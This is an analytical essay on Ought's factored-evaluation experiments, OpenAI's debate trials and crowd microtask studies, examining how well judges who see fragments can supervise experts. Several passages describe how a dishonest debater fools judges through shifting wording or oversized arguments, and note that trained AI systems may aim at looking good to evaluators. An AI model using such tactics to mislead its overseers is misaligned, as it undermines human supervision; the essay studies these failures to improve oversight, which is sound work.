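Christiano, who sat on Ought's board, described the problem as one of paying experts. Someone wants experts to work on a hard problem but can't tell good work from bad, and so can't reward the good work. Could this person divide the judging into smaller pieces, give each piece to other experts and reward them by the same method?

OpenAI ran closely related experiments in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives the example of a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has little reason to take care over anything the layperson won't notice. Christiano expected the same of AI systems, even if training goes well, because training pushes a system towards whatever earns a high score. He wanted judging split into short tasks to work at scale with people before AI systems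 were strong enough to take part, and he expected to substantially revise or even reject the idea along the way.

A reader asked whether economists had already studied this. Christiano answered that research on employers and the people they hire usually assumes that the employer can see, at least partly, how things turned out, such as whether the firm made money. He thought that institutions relied on trusted experts, on someone trustworthy who could follow an expert's explanation, or on watching results, and he knew of none that did well without any of these. Ought's judges had to choose without knowing which expert to trust, without a full explanation to read, and without an outcome to look at.

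Christiano made this argument as a supporter, when the experiments had only begun to grow. It gives a reason to run them but no evidence that the method would succeed.

### How the game worked

Each game started with a question about what a reviewer for Pitchfork, a music website, thought of an album. Two experts read the whole review and each wrote an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words, and could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer.

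Each of those questions started a smaller game of the same kind. Both experts answered the question, and a new judge, who saw only the question and the two answers, had to pick the honest answer. The new judge could also ask questions, which went to further judges. The game could end only if the judges at the bottom of the tree chose an answer without asking anything.

Nobody could lie about a quotation or its position in the review. A judge who saw the sentence "I played it twice in a row" could be sure that the critic had written it, but not that it represented the critic's opinion, because the next sentence might explain that the critic had fallen asleep the first time.

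The character limit left little room for six replies. If it covered everything the judge read, the 91-character main question and two answers of 100 characters each would leave about 360 characters, or 60 for each reply. That is roughly ten words, so a judge who used all six questions would have had to ask ones with very short answers.

Stuhlmüller said in a 2019 talk that Ought told the honest expert to be as accurate as possible and the malicious expert to write a plausible answer that anyone who read the entire text would clearly see was wrong. This ruled out answers that were merely debatable. The malicious expert earned a reward for fooling the judge, but the honest expert earned none for winning, and Ought relied on participants to do the right thing. When the judge chose wrongly, the cause might have been the method or an honest expert who argued badly, and the result alone couldn't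 show which.

### An aircraft carrier made of ice

Ought also used Wikipedia and magazine articles, and Stuhlmüller's talk follows one example step by step. The article describes Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. A judge who has not read the article must decide whether the project could have worked. One expert says the approach had fundamental problems, and the other says it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it.

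The judge asks for the best argument for one answer over the other, and learns that the television show *MythBusters* built a boat from pykrete. The judge then asks how strong this argument is. A new judge gets that question with two answers, one saying the argument is strong and the other saying some claims refute it. One of those claims is that the show's makers doubted the method would work at full size, and the new judge asks whether this is true.

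A third judge receives two answers with different quotations from the article. According to one, pykrete is bulletproof. According to the other, the makers built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. The third judge easily picks the answer about the aircraft carrier, without knowing anything else about the project. Once the reply goes back up the tree, the boat looks like weak support, and the first judge can lean towards the answer about fundamental problems.

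This example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because Stuhlmüller prepared the questions for a talk. The first judge also isn't quite finished, because a weak argument for one answer doesn't make the other right. A careful judge would still ask what the fundamental problems were.

### Contractors instead of volunteers

By October 2019, Ought had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week. Stuhlmüller had planned to run longer and more frequent experiments with contractors instead of volunteers.

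Ought offered the contractors $25 an hour for remote work. Judges and experts took turns, so they did not have to be online at the same time. In its advertisement, Ought said that language skills would matter more than skills in mathematics or engineering. It asked for 5 to 20 hours a week for at least a few months, because participants would need time to become good at the game. So many people applied that Ought had to take the advertisement down for a while.

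If every participant earned the advertised wage, 150 hours a week cost Ought $3,750, or nearly $200,000 a year, a large share of its total spending of around $1 million a year. But participants averaged only about two and a half hours a week, half the advertised minimum. Some contractors worked many more hours, so others must have worked very few. Most of the workforce therefore worked part-time, much as volunteers do.

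### Good strategies did not emerge from play

Ought designed the experiment as a game because it hoped that players would work out for themselves which questions to ask. It would set the rules and tell players how they had done, and it hoped good strategies would spread as more people tried to win.

Some interesting norms and tactics did appear, and Ought listed four strategies. An invented review makes these strategies easier to follow. It praises an album's first half and calls the rest dull. The honest answer is that the critic likes the opening songs but thinks the album runs out of ideas. The malicious answer is that the critic admires the album throughout.

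- Erol Can Akbaba's strategy splits each answer into separate claims. The experts give evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. Here the honest expert has to support two claims, one about each half of the album.
- Liam Donovan's asks the experts how probable it is that each answer is the better one, which parts of the answers are likely to mislead, and which evidence should change the judge's mind most. The honest expert can use this to warn that a glowing quotation refers only to the first half.
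- Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the judge should always ask which procedure to use, then follow it. The honest expert might propose comparing a quotation about the opening songs with one about the closing songs, and the malicious expert might propose counting favourable words. Choosing between these procedures is then a question for another judge.
- Saunders and Mati Roy, who helped to manage the contractors, each suggested having the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in advance, in a standard format. Judges then check the two arguments.

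Ought thought that none of these was enough on its own but that each had something worth developing. It didn't report how often judges chose correctly with any of them.

At least two of the four seem to have come from players. In its acknowledgements for the later film-review experiment, Ought (2020) lists an Erol C A and a Liam D among the participants who gave many hours. So playing the game did produce ideas, but Ought complained that many of the strategies participants tried fitted only the rules of this game and the Pitchfork reviews. It needed strategies that would also work on open-ended questions. This is unsurprising, since players had good reason to look for whatever won the game.

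Ought's staff also found it hard to devise good strategies. Ought concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on the problem, preferably people with a background in probability and logic, and that scattered hours from many people were a poor substitute. This is the judgement of staff who watched the games, and Ought didn't compare the two ways of working. A small full-time group might also have got stuck because the problem itself is hard.

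The OpenAI team made a similar change. Barnes and colleagues first planned to show written debates to online crowd workers and collect many judgements, but worried that these workers would rush. They then tried very smart and motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. After that, the team mostly tested new rules on itself. This gives Ought's conclusion only modest support, because the two groups weren't independent. Christiano and Akbaba worked with both.

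### Mistakes that skill does not remove

Ought also found that even skilled, well-trained participants made mistakes. They sometimes misread the question or the text and gave or chose a wrong answer. In a tree, such a mistake can do a lot of damage, because judges higher up rely on the choice without seeing the reasons for it.

Suppose that each judge makes the right choice 90% of the time, and that answering the main question correctly requires five right choices in a row. This happens only 59% of the time. If three people make each choice and the majority decides, each choice is right about 97% of the time, and all five are right about 87% of the time. These invented figures show why Ought wanted to give the same piece to several people and have them vote, which it called ensembling. In October 2019, Ought was still only looking into this.

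Voting triples the judging work in this example, and it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If a quotation is misleading out of context, all three judges may misread it the same way. The malicious expert had a reason to look for such quotations, so shared mistakes were probably more common in this game than in ordinary work.

### A tree that ran for two months

Ought had moved to judging partly to avoid very large trees, but the trees of judgements also grew too large. In the most extreme case it reported, judges asked 42 subquestions, and 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the main question.

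The tree need not have been deep. A judge may ask six questions, and if each of the six new judges also asks six, that makes 42 subquestions in two levels. Each question needs at least two expert answers and one judgement, so the 42 subquestions and the main question require at least 129 assignments. Judges who came back to read replies before choosing may account for many of the other 66, although Ought gave no breakdown.

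Waiting probably took up most of the two months. If an assignment took half an hour, the whole tree contained less than 100 hours of work, and by October the participants were doing more than that every week. A judge can't choose until the judges below have chosen, and those judges have to wait for experts who may log in only a few times a week. Letting people work at any hour made recruiting easier but probably also slowed the trees down. Ought's software may have added to the delay, because Ought had designed it for producing answers and thought it suited the new game poorly.

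Large trees also make it harder to keep judges from learning about other parts of the tree. The 22 participants averaged nearly nine assignments each, so many of them must have worked on several parts of the same tree. A judge who remembers an earlier part has more information than the 650 characters on the screen, so a correct choice is weaker evidence that isolated judges can choose correctly.

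### Following a single branch

Ought's remedy was a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to explore just one path down the tree and defer to each other's answers everywhere else. If the unfinished tree had two levels below the main question, this rule would have cut it from 42 subquestions to two.

A finished game is more useful than an unfinished one because it at least shows whether the judge picked the honest answer. But the rule leaves most of the tree untested. If the judge chooses correctly, we learn that the judges on one path did their job, not whether other judges could have settled the remaining questions. The rule also requires someone whose role is to cheat to cooperate. A contractor can agree to give way on the other branches, but an AI system that learns only from winning would do so only if the rules made it worthwhile.

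Much then depends on which branch the experts choose. The honest expert has to know where the error is, and Barnes and colleagues describe how this can fail. A dishonest debater presents an argument so large that neither side fully understands it. The honest debater may be sure it contains a flaw but unable to say where, and Barnes and colleagues' rules then require the judge to assume the argument is correct.

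They also found that debaters could exploit vague wording when a debate narrowed to one claim. In one debate, a block of ice with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the ice sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge. "Its displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together. If the honest debater disputed the increase, the dishonest one could say the phrase meant only the ice, whose displacement does increase. If the honest debater disputed the spill, the dishonest one could say it meant the ice and the air together, because the water spills only if the total increases. Neither meaning supports both steps, but a judge who looks at one step at a time may not notice the switch.

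OpenAI's judges could read the earlier rounds for context, but Ought's new judges saw only their own question and its two answers. A change of meaning between branches would therefore have been even harder for Ought's judges to catch. Ought reported no results from games played under the Most Interesting Branch rule, so it's unclear how much this mattered.

### No proof that the method worked

In October 2019, Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even on reading comprehension. To meet its standard, judges would have to consistently pick the honest answer over one from a strong malicious expert. A judge who guesses picks the honest answer half the time, so a handful of correct choices would prove little. Ought didn't publish how many games finished or how many the honest expert won. The difficulties it described are therefore better documented than the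 method's success rate, which could have been anywhere from poor to fairly good.

Stuhlmüller said in his talk that it had taken about six months to arrive at this setup, and that he hoped to have fairly conclusive evidence, for limited sets of questions, within another year or so. But Ought changed its approach after a few months. Its staff would devise the strategies themselves, and participants would test how well people could carry them out, starting with single-layer trees. Ought also assembled a board of ten academics to review its experiments.

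## Checking arguments about film reviews one step at a time

Ought's film-review experiment, reported in January 2020, is the only one of the four main experiments with published figures for how often judges were right. As in the strategy Saunders and Roy had suggested for the music-review game, experts wrote out the whole argument before anyone judged it. The judges no longer asked questions, and they could check the steps in any order without waiting for replies from further down the tree.

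### Building a claim tree

In each trial, an expert from Ought's staff read a randomly chosen film review and wrote a claim about it. The expert could write a true claim or a false one, but had to be at least 90% sure which it was. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The reviews came from the critic Roger Ebert's website. Ought attributed them all to him, but other critics wrote some of them.

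The expert then built an argument called a claim tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert also read the review and added rebuttals, which were short quotations intended to show that the review doesn't support a claim or that the argument takes a quotation out of context.

In an invented example, a critic enjoys a heist film until its last ten minutes. The main claim is "The critic thinks the ending spoils the film." One subclaim is that the critic enjoyed the robbery, with the quotation "For an hour I forgot to blink." Another is that the critic disliked the ending, with the quotation "Then everybody sits down and explains the plot." The second expert adds a rebuttal to the subclaim about the ending: "The last shot is lovely."

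This argument has three steps, and Ought would show each step to different judges, none of whom would see the review itself. Judges on the top step see the main claim and both subclaims. They must assume the subclaims are true and say how likely this makes the main claim. They might object that a critic can dislike an ending without thinking it spoils the film. A second group sees only the subclaim about the robbery and its quotation, and a third sees only the subclaim about the ending, its quotation and the rebuttal.

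Ought made three versions of each tree:

- **Depth 0** is the main claim alone, with no argument. It shows how well people can guess.
- **Depth 1** adds quotations that support the main claim directly, and rebuttals.
- **Depth 2** puts subclaims between the main claim and the quotations, as in the heist example.

At depth 1, an argument has a single step, so each judge sees all of it. Only depth 2 splits an argument between judges. Depth 2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, with one step from the subclaims to the main claim and about three from quotations to subclaims.

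A depth-1 judge read up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttals. A whole review might be 5,000 characters long, in which case the judge saw at most about 8% of it.

### Combining the judges' answers

Each judge gave a probability from 0% to 100% and a written explanation. Ought wrote 51 trees and collected at least four answers for every step in 49 of them. These 49 trees received 2,722 answers: 826 on the main claims alone, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 on the 207 steps at depth 2. That is about 17 answers per step at depth 0 and a little over seven at the other depths. (Ought's table prints 18.86 for depth 0, but 826 divided by 49 is 16.86.)

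Ought's rule for turning several judges' answers into a verdict on the step used two adjustable numbers. The first is a percentile, which sets how much weight the most doubtful judges get. In Ought's example, four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile lies a quarter of the way along this list. Because the list has three gaps, that point is three-quarters of the way from 10% to 20%, or 17.5%. The median, or 50th percentile, is 25%.

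The second number is a threshold, and a step passes if the combined answer is above it. With a threshold of 20%, the step in Ought's example fails if the combined answer is the 25th percentile of the judges' answers and passes if it is the median of those same answers.

A main claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed. Ought compared this verdict with the opinion of the expert who had read the whole review, and treated the expert's opinion as correct.

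### One weak step rejects the whole claim

This rule makes sense because an argument with a broken step doesn't prove its conclusion. But it can also reject sound arguments, since one mistake by a judge is enough to fail them. If judges pass each valid step 90% of the time, and their mistakes on different steps are unrelated, a sound four-step argument passes only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). To pass 90% of sound four-step arguments, judges would have to get each step right 97.4% of the time.

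False claims are easier to catch, since one rejected step is enough. Suppose one of the four steps is invalid, and judges reject it 70% of the time and each valid step 10% of the time. The argument then fails 78% of the time, because judges sometimes miss the invalid step but reject a valid one. A correct verdict on a false claim therefore doesn't prove that the judges found the flaw.

Ought accepted this imbalance because it cared most about not letting false claims through. A system that learns from the judges' verdicts is trained to mislead people each time a false claim passes, which is worse than losing a useful answer because a true claim failed.

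### Results at the three depths

Ought measured accuracy, the share of all claims that the method classified correctly; precision, the share of accepted claims that were true; and recall, the share of true claims that the method accepted. For each depth, Ought searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
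|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72 | 30 | 1 |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Ought said it restricted its analysis to the 49 complete trees, but its results cover 51 trees at depths 0 and 1 and 49 at depth 2. It didn't explain the difference, which is too small to change the overall findings.

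The judges at depth 0 knew nothing useful, as Ought had hoped. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right on 20 of the 51 claims. Someone flipping a coin would score that low about one time in twelve.

At depth 0, the method accepted only two claims and both happened to be true, so its perfect precision there is an accident. The precision of 0.91 at depth 2 is better supported, but it still comes from only eleven accepted claims. Accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83.

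Depth 2 rarely accepted false claims, but it often rejected true ones. Of the 38 claims it rejected, 14 were true, so a rejection was only weak evidence that a claim was false. Rejecting every claim would have been correct for 25 of the 49, while the judges were correct on 34.

The results were correct for 33 of 51 claims at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. Ought said that its results didn't show whether the two depths differed significantly. Splitting the argument let the group consider more quotations than any one judge saw, but there is no clear sign that the extra quotations helped or that the splitting did harm.

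### How one doubtful judge could reject a claim

The parameters for depth 2 are extreme. When a step has seven or eight answers, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest answer, so any single judge who thought a step much less than 23% likely to be valid could in effect veto the whole claim.

Each depth-2 tree received about 32 answers on average. Suppose judges give such a low answer to a valid step just 3% of the time. A tree of valid steps with 32 answers would then have only a 38% chance of avoiding a low answer, close to the 42% of true claims that Ought's method accepted. This is only an illustration, but it shows that low recall doesn't require careless judges. A claim was also more likely to fail if more people happened to judge it, and Ought didn't keep the number of answers per step constant.

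A strict rule had an advantage, because the judges were too trusting. Ought found that using the average answer would have let more false claims through. On most steps the judges' average answer was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. The false claims also seemed more obviously false to the experts who wrote them than to the judges. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but the judges never agreed as widely that a false claim was false.

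Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Ought had expected combining their answers to smooth out occasional mistakes, but the answers differed so much that the outcome depended heavily on how Ought combined them.

### How far 34 out of 49 is from guessing

Someone guessing at random would get 24.5 of 49 claims right on average, usually within three or four claims, and would get 34 or more right about 1 time in 210. If Ought had fixed its rule in advance, 34 correct judgments would be good evidence that the judges did better than chance. The size of their advantage would still be uncertain, because a method that is right on 34 of 49 claims could have a true accuracy anywhere between about 55% and 80%.

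But Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the answers. The best of many settings will tend to be one that happened to suit these particular trees. If a hundred people guessed independently, the chance that at least one would get 34 or more right is over a third. Ought's settings overlapped too much to count as a hundred separate attempts, so the effect of picking the best one must be smaller, but nobody has worked out how small.

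The same problem occurs in medical screening tests, where a score above some cutoff suggests that a patient is ill. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports simulated studies of a depression questionnaire. Choosing the cutoff that looked best in the same data overstated recall (which doctors call sensitivity) by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. Ought had 49 trees and tuned two numbers instead of one. The questionnaire's figures don't carry over to film reviews, but Ought's recall of 0.42 is probably too high as well.

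Tuning alone probably doesn't account for all of the 0.69 accuracy at depth 2. When Ought ran the same search on depth 0 answers, where judges were only guessing, accuracy rose to just 0.55. This is a rough comparison, because it comes from one search on one set of guesses, and the depth 2 trees had several steps each, which gave the search more answers to use.

Ought published the accuracy at three other settings for depth 2. The counts in the last column follow from its figures.

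| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Correct out of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 33 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 29 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 27 |

The 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, a rule someone might choose beforehand, does only a little better than guessing. The median with a threshold of 75% beats guessing by two or three claims. Ought mapped all the possible settings and found that few had high precision and accuracy.

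Ought counted the trees in which judges found at least one step very weak, meaning that the 25th percentile of their answers to that step fell below 25%. Nine of the 25 trees for false claims had such a step, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. This result doesn't rely on the overall verdicts, and it is the best support for Ought's conclusion that judges who see only one step can pick out some bad arguments. In the other 16 trees for false claims, judges found no step that weak.

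Choosing the settings on half the trees and measuring accuracy on the rest would be an easy way to address the tuning problem. Ought published all the trees, answers and explanations, so others could try this, but with about 24 trees in each half, the accuracy estimate would be very uncertain.

### What went wrong in 21 trees

Because the summary figures were so sensitive, Ought also examined the errors one at a time. At the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, it listed nine false claims that passed and twelve true claims that failed, although its published precision and accuracy at this setting imply that eight false claims passed. Most trees had more than one problem.

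| Error | Contributing cause | Trees | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim passed | Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 | Let rebuttals make claims, and train judges better |
| False claim passed | Single steps were too complex | 8 | Smaller steps in larger trees, more practice |
| False claim passed | Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Let rebuttals make claims, and train participants on figurative language |
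| False claim passed | Main claim was not clearly false | 3 | Have several people review each claim first |
| False claim passed | Rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 | Check the rebuttals |
| True claim failed | Evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 | Deeper trees |
| True claim failed | Main claim was not clearly true | 5 | Have several people review each claim first |
| True claim failed | Tree gave too little clear evidence | 3 | Check the trees |
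| True claim failed | Claim was ambiguous or badly defined | 3 | Check the trees |
| True claim failed | Subclaims were too specific | 3 | Check the trees |

In eight of the 21 errors, the main claim was doubtful, so the expert may have been wrong and the judges right. Removing these trees would raise the accuracy unfairly, because Ought looked for doubtful claims only among the errors. There may be just as many among the claims that judges classified the same way as the expert.

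### Kids, brats and a missing sentence

Several false claims passed because a quotation meant something different without the rest of the review. One was that a film features a group of high-school activists, supported by the quotations "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotations could reasonably picture the activists as teenagers.

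The critic was calling the characters immature. The remark about rich kids describes a cliché about activists that, according to the critic, the film falls back on. The review also describes one member of the group as a former aid worker who trained at Stanford University. A short rebuttal could have quoted this to show that at least one activist was an adult, but without reading the whole page, the judge would still have had to guess about the others.

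Ought described the general pattern in terms of probability. If S is the false claim, q the quotation and t the whole text, then P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1. The quotation alone makes the claim likely, and the rest of the text makes it very unlikely. Sometimes a quotation of 300 characters would have corrected the impression, but the limit was 200. In other cases the correction was spread across the whole review, so no quotation of reasonable length would have contained it.

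This suggests testing whether a task is self-contained by having someone repeat it with the missing context and seeing whether the answer changes. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes such a test for automatic fact-checking, because judging whether a sentence is clear enough by itself is subjective. One of its examples is a claim that repeats John's comments without mentioning that he made them in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. Ought's data allowed a rough version of this test, since the experts had read each review and also gave probabilities for the subclaims. But the experts had written those claims themselves, so giving the review to some of the ordinary judges would have allowed a better comparison.

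Another false claim was that the critic was glad a film's political statement had reached the rest of the world despite the film being banned in China. Its subclaims were that the critic emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, its criticism of Chinese communism and its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban.

All four sound relevant, but none shows that the critic was glad about the political statement in particular. The critic was excited by the film's artistic view of history. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no sentence in the review described what the argument had left out. In the music-review game, a judge could have asked for a quotation about the political statement, but judges here couldn't ask for more evidence.

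Lost context only partly explains this failure. A careful judge could have noticed that the last subclaim was about the film and the main claim was about its politics, since both were on the screen. The step was meant to be small, but it required judges to compare four subclaims with the exact wording of a fifth sentence. Ought concluded that many of its steps were still too complex.

### A paragraph that no quotation can replace

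True claims more often failed because the review never stated the point directly. Ought's example is a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, puts up with a series of small injustices. She looks after an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound sympathetic and observant, but no single sentence says much about its quality.

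An expert who wants to use this paragraph as evidence has to quote a few sentences from it. A judge who reads about the truck will see a plot summary, not a convincing reason to think the critic liked the film. The expert can add a subclaim that the paragraph as a whole is favourable, but the judge who checks it sees only the quotations, so the same difficulty remains.

However, the critic says outright elsewhere in the review that the film is worth seeing, so an expert who needed direct evidence of a favourable opinion could have quoted that. The paragraph illustrates how meaning can be spread over a passage, but it doesn't prove that this particular claim was impossible to defend.

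Ought thought that some of these failures reflected fundamental limits of small trees, but ordinary mistakes in building the trees make this hard to judge. Of the six trees with ambiguous or indirect evidence, five also had an error by the expert who built the tree, such as a badly defined claim. Expert mistakes contributed substantially to eight of the twelve failures of true claims. These experts were Ought's own staff and understood the method, so writing a good claim tree seems to be difficult in itself.

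### Flaws that Ought listed

Ought asked readers to interpret its results cautiously and published a long list of problems. For each main claim, one staff member wrote both the claim and the argument for it, after being told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support best. The staff knew what the experiment was for, which might have biased them. The claims also stayed close to the text, because small trees can't support anything more ambitious, so the results may be weak evidence about claims that require longer inferences. Ought argued that it probably hadn't picked unusually convenient claims, because the results were so unclear.

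The staff might also have been worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones. Judges could then have rejected false claims because the arguments for them were weak, even if they couldn't have resisted a skilled deceiver. Ought suggested that future experimenters check this. It matters because a method for supervising AI systems would have to work against arguments that are as persuasive as possible.

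Depth 2 also had an unfair advantage over depth 1. Judges on the top step of a depth-2 tree could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges saw at most 400 characters in all. Some of the extra text was standard wording that carried no information. Since depth 2 did hardly any better, removing the advantage would be more likely to weaken the case for deeper trees than to strengthen it.

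Ought didn't preregister the experiment, meaning it didn't publish its analysis rules before collecting data. It had set a threshold beforehand based on earlier work, but the new setup differed too much for that threshold to be useful. The instructions to judges also changed slightly during the experiment, although Ought didn't think this affected the results much.

Finally, there weren't enough participants to keep everyone isolated, so many of them judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to limit this by asking participants to report when they had already seen related material, excluding those answers, and never showing anyone both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. Some knowledge probably still carried over from other steps, and it could have changed their answers. *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact* (2020) reports that people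 in online debates rated the impact of the same claim differently when it appeared in a different line of argument.

Ought had no judges read a whole depth-2 argument at once, with its main claim, subclaims, quotations and rebuttals, so we can't tell whether the errors came from splitting the argument or from the argument itself. If people who saw everything had also accepted the argument about the high-school activists, the quotations would be at fault. Ought also didn't report how long the judgements took. At one minute each, 32 answers per claim would take about half an hour, while one person could read a 5,000-character review in about four minutes.

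### Remedies that Ought did not get to try

Ought proposed letting rebuttals be claims with their own supporting quotations and rebuttals. The second expert could then have written "Nothing here shows that the critic cared about the political statement", and judges could have checked that claim. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) later used trees with both supporting and attacking arguments, with language models in place of people. Ought also suggested having different people write the claims and the trees, recruiting more participants, and starting with simpler material, such as arguments about arithmetic, to find out why judges disagreed so much.

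Ought's other main remedy was larger trees, which would allow smaller steps and more room for indirect evidence. It hoped that a tree of depth 5 would eventually settle more claims reliably than one of depth 2, and that the method could be used on whole collections of books. But every added step is another chance to reject a true claim. If each claim has three subclaims, a depth-5 tree has 121 steps. Under Ought's rule that one weak step rejects the claim, judges would have to pass valid steps 99.9% of the time to accept 90% of true claims. Deeper trees can therefore help only if the steps become much easier or Ought replaces that rule. The experiment gives no sign that the steps would become much easier, since depth-2 judges still disagreed widely over steps with only a few hundred characters of text.

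Evans (2020) announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* and repeated Ought's view that more varied evidence, larger trees and different guidelines should improve them. Ought had said that it couldn't be confident these remedies would work. Wei Dai commented on the announcement that the experiments didn't seem very conclusive and asked whether anyone knew what had happened to the planned follow-ups. Nobody replied to him there. Ought later wrote that it had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, so it had already stopped when it published the list of remedies.

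## Controlled studies of short tasks in paid crowd work and programming

Ought never compared a group doing a whole task with a similar group doing it in pieces. Researchers who study paid crowd work have, though mostly on simpler tasks than Ought's. On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, strangers do microtasks, which usually take from a few seconds to a few minutes. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), which applies crowd-work methods to language models, cites a figure of about 30% for low-quality results. To improve quality, researchers developed workflows, which split a large job into a planned series of microtasks.

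In most of these studies, someone who understood the whole job designed the short tasks beforehand, whereas participants in Ought's reading sessions had to divide each question themselves, working 90 seconds at a time.

### A receipt added up whole or line by line

In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) gave each of 110 crowd workers one of three small jobs. Forty-two added up ten prices on a receipt, 28 sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained, and 40 typed out about 30 seconds of an audiobook. Each worker did the job four times, twice whole and twice in pieces, in random order.

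In the split version of the receipt job, the worker saw one price at a time and added it to a running total. Sorters saw two lines at a time and picked the one with more odd numbers, and the software worked out the order from their choices. The audio came in five short clips, cut at natural pauses.

Splitting slowed down the receipt and sorting tasks. A whole receipt took about 55 seconds. Cheng and colleagues write that the split version took about 42 seconds longer, but their statistical table gives only 19, so the slowdown was somewhere between a third and three-quarters. The extra time went to work that splitting created. For example, a worker types ten totals instead of one. Sorting seven lines by the study's method takes about 13 comparisons on average, so a worker looks at about 27 lines instead of seven. Transcription took no longer in pieces, perhaps because people already pause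 a recording every few seconds to type it out.

Workers also made fewer mistakes when the work was split into pieces, and the difference was too consistent across the three jobs to be due to chance. For receipts, the estimated share of wrong totals fell from about 10% to 5%. On average, 77% of workers preferred the split version, and they rated it as slightly less demanding.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the pieces helped because they made people write down results they would otherwise have kept in their heads. People who did the whole job could choose their own methods and tended to choose quick, less accurate ones. They might have caught just as many errors if they had spent the extra time checking their answers, but the experiment did not test this.

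In half of the rounds, workers had to stop and solve a sum eight times, about ten seconds apart. Excluding the time spent on the sums, these interruptions slowed people doing the whole job but barely affected people working in pieces. The evidence for this difference is weak across the three jobs combined, although interruptions clearly slowed people adding up whole receipts. Each interruption lasted about seven seconds, so the experiment can't show whether small pieces help someone who returns to a project after a week.

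Each worker did all the pieces of their own job, so nobody had to hand work over to someone else. The running total also contained everything a worker needed from the earlier steps. Ought's readers had no equivalent, because a single number can't sum up how a narrator feels about her uncle. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that many complex tasks have no obvious structure to split along.

The order of the pieces helped too. *Chain Reactions* (Cai, Iqbal and Teevan, 2016) found that people finished simple writing microtasks faster when the previous one was of the same type. Adding ten prices in a row is about the most favourable order possible, because every task is the same type.

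### Seven programmers who each see one function

Programming is closer to Ought's Relay experiment. A programming microtask gives a developer one function (a part of a program that does a single job), a short description of its purpose and any code others have already written for it. The developer picks a behaviour the function still lacks, writes a test for it, and then writes the few lines of code that pass the test. For a function that calculates delivery charges, one behaviour might be free delivery on large orders. The developer doesn't see the rest of the program and shouldn't need to, because the description is supposed to contain everything relevant.

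Someone still has to decide beforehand what the program must do and which kinds of data it handles, but software can then do some of the splitting. CrowdCode, the system described in *Microtask programming*, tracks which pieces of a program depend on each other. When somebody changes one piece, the system notifies the pieces that depend on it and creates new microtasks where needed. Relay players had to notice the effects of a change themselves.

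*Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020) reports a feasibility study in which developers built most of a small to-do list program through microtasks. They submitted their first microtask within half an hour of starting and completed 350, with a median time of under five minutes. Of the 34 behaviours the program needed, 27 worked correctly. This is much better than Relay's result, but the study had no comparison group.

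In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza randomly divided 28 developers into two groups. Everyone worked for four hours on the same small program for an online shop. Fourteen developers worked alone with ordinary programming tools and a list of ordinary tasks. The other 14 worked in crowds of seven and did only microtasks. The researchers ran hidden tests to count how many of each program's behaviours worked, and four reviewers rated the code without knowing which group had written it.

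| | Working alone | Microtasks in a crowd of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first finished contribution | 164 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Work finished per session | 1 | 5.76 times as much |
| Output per developer per hour | 1.3 times as much | 1 |
| Code quality | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The crowd of seven used 28 hours of labour in total to do what one developer would have done in about 23, or roughly a fifth more. Aghayi and LaToza's figure for output per developer implies about 30% more labour for the same work. Either way, the crowd finished in one afternoon what would have taken a lone developer about three working days.

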